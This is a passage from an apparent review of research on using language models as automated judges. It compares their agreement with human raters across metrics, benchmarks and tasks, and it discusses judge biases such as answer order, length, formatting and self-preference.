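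Newer judges did not consistently do better than the original ones. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two methods that combine several verdicts from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Each of the five matched the pooled label more closely than the original judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. Human disagreement doesn't explain the shortfall, because the five judges reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68 even on summaries that all three raters had scored identically for adequacy. Some results were better, such as CodeVisionary's 0.52 on readability, compared with the held-out person's 0.40. The newer models used the prompts that had worked best with older models in the original studies, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

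For readers who need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives more weight to items on which people agree:

$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\ R_i - H_i)$$

For item *i*, $H_i$ is the average distance between two people's scores, $J_i$ is the average distance between the judge's score and a person's, and $R_i$ is the average distance between a random score and a person's. A judge that scores at random gets about 0, and a judge that agrees with people as closely as they agree with one another gets 1.

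In the paper's worked example, three people rate three items on a scale of 1 to 5. The item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and the item rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. The item rated 1, 3 and 5 has no weight because its ratings are further apart than random scores would be. A judge that gives each of the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60.

On the commit messages, the original GPT-4 scored 0.75 for *what* and 0.87 for *why*, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 and 0.76. A few judges scored above 1 on readability, but people's readability ratings were barely closer to one another than to random scores, so the measure can't separate good judges from poor ones there.

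### When more than one rating is defensible

A single rater can sometimes see two ratings as reasonable, so disagreement is not always noise around one correct rating. For example, when a guest says the open window is making the room chilly, the reply "Close it yourself, then" could be rude, or it could be a joke between old friends. A rater asked to label the reply "rude" or "not rude" has to pick one without knowing which it was.

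Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context, as in the chilly room example, or when the instructions don't fully define a term such as "toxic". They distinguish forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, from a response set, in which a rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

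Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that a researcher can't recover afterwards. For example, 100 people might rate whether a reply is rude. Thirty think only "rude" is reasonable, 40 think only "not rude" is, and 30 accept both. If the people who accept both split evenly when forced to choose, "rude" gets 45 votes and "not rude" gets 55. A second reply could get the same votes from people who each accept only one answer. Sixty people accept "rude" for the first reply but only 45 do for the second, so a moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half of people could reasonably call rude should remove only the first. The moderator couldn't tell this from the votes, which are the same for both replies.

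A judge can also agree with people about which answers are reasonable and still disagree with them when forced to choose one. If people who accept both "rude" and "not rude" usually choose "not rude", and the judge usually chooses "rude", measured agreement falls. Another judge might score higher because it breaks ties as people do, even if it is worse at recognizing which answers are defensible.

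Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 11 rating tasks. Each model answered every item ten times in each format. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement. When the researchers used response sets to decide which comments to filter out, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions.

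The researchers had to simulate the human response sets in these experiments, though, because the existing data contained only forced choices. They tried different assumptions about how often a person who had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until that rate reached about 20% to 30%, so how much the problem matters in practice depends on how often real raters see more than one defensible answer.

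They first recommend removing the ambiguity where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Otherwise, researchers should collect response sets and compare how often people and the judge accept each option. If they already have forced choices, they can collect both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items to estimate how people choose between options they find reasonable. If they have only forced choices, they should compare the distribution of human votes with that of the judge's repeated verdicts. Response sets may take raters more effort, and the method covers only fixed options, so it doesn't apply to scores on a continuous scale.

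### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these measures includes a threshold for how closely a judge should match human ratings. Han and colleagues call a judge human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, which in their data meant values from 0.781 to 0.816. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a formal yes-or-no test of whether using the judge is a reasonable alternative to hiring another person, given that people cost more.

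The test needs at least three human raters, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 items. For each item, the researcher holds out one rater and checks who is closer to the remaining raters, the judge or the held-out person. Ties count for both. Over all items, $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is the share on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ is the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. The test then compares two hypotheses:

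$$H_0: \rho_{\text{judge}} \le \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1: \rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ represents the cost and effort saved by using a judge. In the experiments it was 0.2 when the raters were experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Suppose the judge is at least as close to the other raters as the held-out person is on 70% of items, and the held-out person is at least as close as the judge on 80%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 60% by more than chance would explain, which it may well do. With an allowance of 0.1, it fails because it has to beat 70% and only equals it.

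The researcher repeats the test with each rater held out, corrects for having run several tests, and calculates the share of raters the judge "wins" against. The judge passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5. A judge can win against a rater while being less accurate than that person, as long as the gap is smaller than the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On two of these, SummEval and MT-Bench, no model passed when given instructions alone. When the prompt also included four worked examples, two models passed on SummEval, but none passed on MT-Bench, despite the high agreement that Zheng and colleagues had reported there. The failure on MT-Bench is weak evidence against judges, because each item in this test had only about two human ratings, so holding one person out usually left the judge with a single person's opinion to match.

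The test also requires raters who have scored many of the same items, and large projects often spread the work so widely that no two people share more than a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement with a version that never uses the raters' identities. It draws a random sample of items, picks three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement, and repeats the process a few hundred times.

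The judge passes if the swap almost never lowers alpha by more than a set margin. With three ratings per item, the recommended margin is a tenth of the human disagreement:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{people}})$$

If the human raters' alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so alpha must stay above 0.56 in at least 95% of the repetitions. The margin shifts slightly from one sample to the next.

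Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs passed. Using the best prompt for each pair raised this to 95, though that figure is somewhat optimistic because the prompts were chosen after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed at identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating persuasiveness.

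These results are more favourable than those of He and colleagues, who found that newer models mostly scored below a held-out person. The tasks differ, and the replacement test allows a small loss, so a judge slightly worse than a person can pass it but still fall below the held-out baseline.

One dataset, of small photographs, came with correct labels. On it, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for a factual task, but the test can't detect errors that judges and people share. Passing also means little when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test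 only when alpha is 0.2 or above, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that.

Both tests also favour judges that give the typical opinion. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their measure always predicts the majority choice or the average score. On a dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed when all raters were pooled. But when Omar and colleagues ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three models failed among Latinx raters.

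### Experts, crowdworkers or users?

An automated judge that matches one group of people may not match another, so researchers need to decide whose ratings it should match. Experts are the better choice when rating an answer takes special knowledge, such as whether a legal argument is sound. Crowdworkers are cheaper and may rate more like the general public, but many lack that knowledge. The choice matters even for empathy, because experts and crowdworkers differ in how consistently they rate it.

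Readers often can't tell how researchers decided whose ratings to use. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people rated longer texts written by models. Only around half included the raters' guidelines or explained the choice of qualities to be rated, and many left out important details about who the raters were. The review itself produced disagreement, even on factual questions. When trained readers answered yes-or-no questions about what a paper reported, they matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

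What people have heard about a chatbot affects their opinion of it. This complicates using its users as raters, even when the aim is to find out which chatbot serves people best. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment with 162 people in the United States. Each person used one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. They then used the model for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms.

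Before starting, people who expected a stronger model than the one they were about to use rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. Because of how the experiment paired models with descriptions, it remained even though the people with inflated expectations were using weaker models, on average, than the people with low expectations.

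The quality of the finished work depended on the model, with no clear effect of the description. But quality did not predict how people's opinions changed, as its standardised effects on the two opinion scales were −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero. Whether the model had met expectations had effects of 0.47 and 0.50, and changes in people's confidence in working with it had effects of 0.47 and 0.36.

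The finding about quality is less certain than the finding about expectations because it relies on a GPT-5 judge, whose scores for the finished work had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings. People agreed no better with one another, but noisy scores still make a real link between quality and opinion harder to detect. The judge's scores did reflect the difference between stronger and weaker models.

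Morabito and colleagues argue that user preference data, including the votes behind public rankings, partly measure users' expectations. Their participants believed they knew which model they were using and gave it an overall rating, whereas Arena's voters compare unnamed models. The result therefore applies most directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside named products. Expectations could still affect anonymous votes if people recognise a model from its style, but the experiment didn't test this.

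### Are human ratings a good enough standard?

Chehbouni and colleagues object more broadly to using judges as stand-ins for people. Researchers have mostly defended judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores, which measurement theorists call convergent validity. That defence depends on sound human scores. But Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation, which found that researchers defined the same qualities differently or not at all and often gave raters vague instructions. If it is unclear what the human scores measured, it is equally unclear what a judge that correlates with them measures.

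Their other arguments would apply even if the human ratings were sound. Judges often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's, and they mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Researchers tend to validate judges on public datasets that may have been in the models' training data. On contested subjects such as hate speech, judges that mostly agree with one another could hide differences of opinion that researchers ought to know about.

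Chehbouni and colleagues still see uses for judges, such as sparing people from reading traumatic material, and ask for clearer standards suited to each task. Their argument shows that a correlation with human scores isn't enough to validate a judge. It is less persuasive as a reason to give human agreement a smaller role. Unsound ratings can't show whether a judge is good or bad, so a researcher who distrusts them has a reason to collect better ones.

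How far human ratings can be wrong also depends on the quality being rated. Raters can all be mistaken about whether a proof is correct, and a researcher can check the proof. It is much harder to see how nearly everyone could be mistaken in finding a reply rude, since rudeness depends largely on how people take it. Omar and colleagues similarly assume that human judgement defines the correct label when nothing else can settle which answer is better.

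Agreement among automated judges can't replace human ratings. In the Indian-language data, Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges agreed with one another about whether the language was acceptable as much as people did, with correlations of 0.356 and 0.357. But the judges' correlation with people was 0.207, or 58% of the human level. The judges reached 88% of the human level when rating whether an answer met the task's requirements, which raters could verify. Relying on the judges' consensus would therefore have been most misleading where people had no simple way to check the answer.

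Chen and colleagues test validity more directly by editing the text. A good judge should change its verdict when a small edit changes the quality being measured, but not when it changes only the style. They tested seven judges in four subject areas. Among results with a stability score of at least 0.90 out of 1, the average was 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. For example, the judges usually detected when a claim had become broader but often failed to detect when it had become more certain. This weakness can go unseen in agreement figures. The researchers still needed people to confirm which way each edit had changed the text, and they set a minimum level of agreement for those people in advance.

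## How closely do judges match people on general answers, and where do they differ?

The best-known evidence that judges match people comes from the MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. Its 80 questions cover eight areas, including writing, maths and role-play, and each has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80, from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. The table shows how often two verdicts matched on the opening questions.

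| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The widely quoted figure of more than 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people leaves out ties, covering only the 859 of 1,343 comparisons in which both picked a winner. The researchers counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places, so the figure also excludes these inconsistent verdicts. Leaving out ties raises agreement rates even more for weaker judges. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5 matched voters 83% of the time without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, GPT-3.5 matched them 54% of the time and GPT-4 64%.

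The comparison with people is fair in that it sets one judge against one person, with no pooled label to make the judge's task easier. But many of the comparisons were easy because the six models differed so much in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people on roughly 70% of untied comparisons when the two models won about equally often, and on nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Someone using a judge to choose between two similar models should expect agreement nearer 70%.

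Some of the disagreements may have been mistakes by the human raters. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. A fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong verdict, so these figures don't show how often GPT-4 was right.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

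In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. Only MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons, tests agreement with human preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, labeled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, and the labels come from how its makers constructed the pairs. The table shows nine of the judges. Raw agreement excludes pairs that people called ties.

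| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
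| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

Raw agreement with human votes ranged from 79% to 85% across the 21 judges. The best did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023, although the two studies treated a judge's ties differently. MT-Bench probably has little room to show improvement, because people agreed with one another on only 81% of untied comparisons. Progress is clearer on JudgeBench, where kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, while the same three models are within 0.01 of one another on MT-Bench.

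The order of the judges also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 goes from 17th to 5th. Judges with neighbouring ranks on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 kappa on average, so some of this movement is noise. Llama's fall is not noise, because its JudgeBench kappa is about a third of the leaders'. A judge can therefore match people's preferences as well as the best models do and still be poor at recognising the correct answer.

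Much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench comes from ties, which only the kappa calculation appears to include. If each answer in an untied pair wins half the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70, well above the reported 0.51. Gemini therefore agrees with people fairly well when they have a clear preference, but much less well about which pairs of answers are equally good.

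These results come from a single prompt, and the researchers switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it. Judges that reason before giving a verdict might do better, especially on JudgeBench.

### Agreement varies by task

In MT-Bench, judges decide which answer is better overall. Researchers also use judges to rate narrower qualities, such as whether a summary is accurate or a translation is good. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 existing sets of human ratings, with more than 70,000 items in total. This collection is called JUDGE-BENCH and is unrelated to the JudgeBench in the table above. The models usually received the same instructions as the human raters.

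GPT-4o, the best judge overall, had an average kappa of 0.28 on category labels and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on scores. The averages hide very large differences between tasks:

| Task | Statistic | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chatbot conversations, category labels (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
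| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot conversations, scores (Topical Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The human figures are somewhat too high because they compare each rater with a pooled label that includes that rater's own scores. This effect is too small to explain the gap on chatbot conversations. Differences in how hard the tasks are for people don't explain the pattern either, because people agreed about equally well on recipes and on chatbot conversations, while GPT-4o did very well on the recipes but badly on the conversations.

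Judges agreed least with people on safety ratings. Some models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a label, and the researchers replaced these unusable replies with random ones. GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 on those conversations means it disagreed with the human labels more often than chance would predict. The random replacements can't explain this, because they pull kappa towards 0.

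Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every model's scores correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, but they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Asking the models to reason first, showing them examples and rewording the prompts did not consistently improve their agreement with people. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the individual figures are out of date, but the recommendation to check a judge separately on each new task still holds.

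Expert work can be hard for newer judges to assess too. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write machine-learning research plans. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one the model wrote before training. The researchers then had three automated judges make the same comparisons and measured their agreement with the expert majority.

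| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority vote of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

GPT-5 and Gemini have almost the same raw agreement but quite different kappas, because Gemini favoured the trained model more often. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their verdicts, so a judge that favours it matches many of those verdicts by chance. In a wider set of comparisons between the same two models, Gemini chose the trained model's plan 80% of the time and GPT-5 62%. The kappas imply chance agreement of about 64% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-5.

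The results were more extreme when the experts and judges decided which plan better met the stated requirements. Claude agreed with the experts 78% of the time, but its kappa was −0.09. With only 100 goals, the overall kappas have margins of error of about 0.2, so the data can't establish that GPT-5 is a better judge than Gemini.

The experts' majority verdict was clearly noisy for many goals. All three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each had independently picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time, without looking at the individual plans, they would have been unanimous on about 37. The actual count may be lower partly because experts could also score the two plans equally.

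The judges were also much stricter than the experts. Each research goal came with a checklist of things a good plan should include. The individual judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts said a plan met an item, but 89% to 98% of the time when most experts said it didn't. Goel and colleagues noticed that the experts gave credit for items that a plan addressed imperfectly. The judge in Zhu's checklist study erred toward leniency, so judges aren't consistently strict or lenient.

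### Do several judges do better than one?

Taking a majority vote of several judges should help if they make different mistakes. *Replacing Judges with Juries*, by Verga and colleagues (2024), reported that panels of smaller, varied models beat a single large judge on six datasets. In the research-plan study, however, the panel scored 69.2%, lower than GPT-5 or Gemini alone. Even if the three judges had made independent errors, their majority would have been right only about 74.6% of the time, because Claude's verdicts were no better than chance. The margins of error are too wide to show that the panel was worse than GPT-5, but nothing suggests it was better.

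Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found. The paper measures this with the effective number of votes, a statistic from survey sampling. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation $\rho$, then *n* judges are worth this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges are worth two independent votes when $\rho$ is about 0.44. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. The best single judge in the study beat the panel, because the majority vote combined its verdicts with those of weaker judges that shared the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* treats this as consistent with the 2024 result, since a panel's value depends on how varied its members are and whether one of them is much better than the rest.

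Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested a panel of eight judges on a question of taste, where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. The researchers took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement before, early in, late in or after the answer. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, and could choose a tie. In half the comparisons, the advertisement was labelled as sponsored.

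The eight judges, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 44% to 50% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on other human choices from the same study, reached 51% with labelled advertisements and 56% with unlabelled ones. The majority vote of all eight judges was significantly less accurate than Qwen3-8B in both conditions.

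For overall preference, all but one of the judges gave their highest score to placing the advertisement at the end, whether or not it had a label. People also preferred the end when the advertisement had a label, but they preferred a late position within the answer when it didn't. A majority vote can't remove an error that nearly every judge on the panel makes, but training on human choices can, at least for the task on which the model was trained.

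The highest accuracy a judge could reach on these comparisons is unclear, because the study collected only about one human choice for each question about each pair, too few to measure how often two people would agree. Overall human preferences for the four positions were very stable when Ai and colleagues compared random halves of the data. The judges' preference for the end is therefore a more reliable finding than their low accuracy on single comparisons.

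### The order of the answers

Early judges often changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. In Zheng and colleagues' test with similar answers, GPT-4 was the most consistent judge. It kept its verdict in 65% of pairs, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude-v1. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised its consistency to 56%, so part of its bias had been towards the name "Assistant A".

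The strongest judges have improved greatly on ordinary answers. Norman and colleagues measured how often 17 of their judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped order. The average was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where the answers are harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both, while GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs. Qwen 3 8B did so on 19% and 37%, even though it almost always repeats its verdict when the order stays the same.

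The order of the answers still strongly affects verdicts when the two are nearly the same. In the advertising study, where the two answers differed only in where the advertisement appeared, swapping their order produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the most stable judge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in that study, so a low rate on MT-Bench doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, but this leaves many close comparisons without a winner.

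### Length and formatting

In 2023, some automated judges preferred longer answers even when the extra text was worthless. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that a list of five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

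In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict, with a correlation of about 0.01 or less for each of 21 judges. They caution that other prompts or tasks might give a different result. Even if a judge's verdicts don't depend on length, they can still differ from people's, because people may prefer longer answers.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared judges with people directly. They used six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, and two sets of human ratings: 5,000 Chatbot Arena votes and about 2,800 scored answers from a benchmark called BigGen Bench. Their statistical model treats a judge's underlying score for an answer as the human score plus adjustments for features of the text:

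$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \dots$$

Each $X$ is a feature, such as length, and each $\gamma$ shows how the judge's treatment of that feature differs from people's. A positive $\gamma$ means that the judge values the feature more than people do, and a negative one means that people value it more. For Chatbot Arena votes, $X$ is the difference between the two answers, in standard deviations. Three features had a statistically significant coefficient for every judge:

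| Feature | GPT-4.1 | Range for all six judges | Who values it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −0.54 to −2.05 | People |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.32 to −1.27 | People |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.25 to +0.77 | Judges |

Suppose people like two answers equally and one is longer by one standard deviation. According to the statistical model, the extra length multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 picks the longer answer by $e^{-0.54}$, or about 0.58. If one answer instead has one standard deviation more bold text, the odds that GPT-4.1 picks it are multiplied by 1.28. A judge with a negative coefficient for length may still favor long answers, but less than people do.

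On BigGen Bench, the estimate for length was also negative for all six judges. Three of them clearly gave more credit than people did for structural elements, which fits the result for bold text. Maia Polo and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between judges and people on technical questions from Chatbot Arena, but that subset was smaller, so real differences would have been harder to detect.

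Maia Polo and colleagues' result on length conflicts with the work behind AlpacaEval, an automated chatbot ranking that corrects for length because its designers found that judges favoured long answers. Their negative coefficient for length also held for GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. They suggest that the results differ because they compared judges and people on individual answers, while the AlpacaEval researchers compared rankings of whole models.

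Random error in the judges' scores could also produce part of the negative coefficient for length. If people tend to prefer longer answers and a judge's score is only a rough guide to their preferences, length will help predict human votes even when the judge has no bias about length. Random error is less likely to explain the result for bold text, because people would have to dislike bold text when other features are equal. The researchers didn't edit any answers to change their length or formatting, so the coefficients don't prove that these features caused the differences. They do suggest that penalising long answers by default could move some judges further from human preferences.

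### A model's own writing

Developers often use a model to judge its own answers against those of competing models, so a preference for its own writing would distort the result. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited to show whether models prefer their own answers. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

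Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that judges may be biased towards machine-written text, but their evidence is indirect. All their models agreed with people more closely when rating human-written text than when rating model-written text. However, the two kinds of text came from different tasks. The human-written items often tested properties such as grammaticality, while the model-written ones included summaries and dialogue, so a difference in difficulty could produce the gap without any bias.

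A model can deserve a high score even when it is one of its own judges. GPT-5-Thinking wrote the highest-scoring research plans in Goel and colleagues' automated tests, where it was also one of three judges. The pattern of results stayed the same without the scores it gave. This rules out self-preference as the main reason for its lead, though the other two judges could favor the same kind of writing.

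### Small edits that change the meaning

The editing test by Chen and colleagues also covers changes that should affect a verdict, unlike the features behind the biases above. They asked whether scientific and other claims went beyond their evidence, and edited single sentences to make the claims go further. For example, "The method may improve performance in this basin" could become a broader claim about all basins, or a more certain claim that the method "substantially and consistently improves" performance.

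One model wrote the edits, a model from a different family checked them, and three people decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original. The people didn't know which sentence had been edited. Of the 288 edits meant to change the meaning, they confirmed 246. The researchers also made harmless edits, such as reordering a sentence or changing its formatting, and kept the 96 that people agreed did not change the meaning. They dropped the edits that added padding, because the three people often disagreed about whether the extra words changed the claim.

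Seven judges from other model families then graded the sentences. The researchers measured each judge's stability, the share of harmless edits that left its verdict unchanged, and its responsiveness, the share of meaningful edits that changed it. A judge that always gives the same verdict has a stability of 1 and a responsiveness of 0, so neither figure is useful alone. The researchers therefore turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that gave it a stability of at least 0.90, then compared responsiveness.

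At an average stability of 0.945 and responsiveness of 0.319, the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that had changed the meaning.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "most" for "some" | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Claim extended to a wider population | 29.9% |
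| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Harmless: clauses reordered | 8.4% |
| Harmless: change of tone or formality | 5.3% |
| Harmless: change of formatting | 2.9% |

Edits that made a claim broader changed the judges' verdicts 38% of the time on average, compared with 26% for edits that made it more certain. All seven judges showed this difference, though it was negligible for one. These judges would often give a cautious answer and an overconfident one the same verdict. Human annotators recognised both kinds of edit about equally well.

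The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56% of the meaningful edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, to 9%. All seven judges were fairly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well do better. A judge might also detect an edit that is too small to change its verdict. The test covers only whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, so it doesn't show how judges respond to small changes in other qualities, such as helpfulness.

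A judge can have this weakness and still agree with many human votes. Chen and colleagues' simple programs matched 67.4% of the MT-Bench votes using only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. Similar programs matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench. Its designers had tried to prevent a bias towards length by making the chosen answers no longer than the rejected ones overall, and as a result, picking the shorter answer matches the label in 59.7% of pairs.

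The judges in Norman and colleagues' study matched 79% to 85% of untied MT-Bench votes, so they use more than these programs can detect. The programs' 67% doesn't prove that people voted on style, because the same six models wrote all the answers in MT-Bench, and a program may have learned to recognise the better models from how they write. Chen and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the figure reflects a human preference for length.

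## How well do judges rate empathy and social skill?

A reply can be accurate and well written but still make a person in distress feel worse. Researchers usually break empathy into narrower questions that are easier to judge, such as whether the reply asks about the person's feelings or gives unrequested advice. How closely an automated judge matches human raters depends heavily on the question and on whose ratings are used as the standard.

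### Experts, crowdworkers and a judge on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared all three kinds of rater on 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections. In each conversation, a person tries to support someone with a personal problem, though in one collection a chatbot plays the person with the problem. The researchers used the rating framework that came with each collection.

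| Framework | Questions | Scale | What raters score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 3 | 1–5 | Empathy, relevance and fluency |
| EPITOME | 3 | 0–2 | Warmth, exploring the person's experiences, and communicating an understanding of them |
| Perceived Empathy | 9 | 1–7 | Mostly how the reply would make the person feel, such as understood or accepted |
| Lend an Ear | 6 | 1–5 | Three helpful habits, such as encouraging the person to say more, and three unhelpful ones, such as dismissing their emotions |

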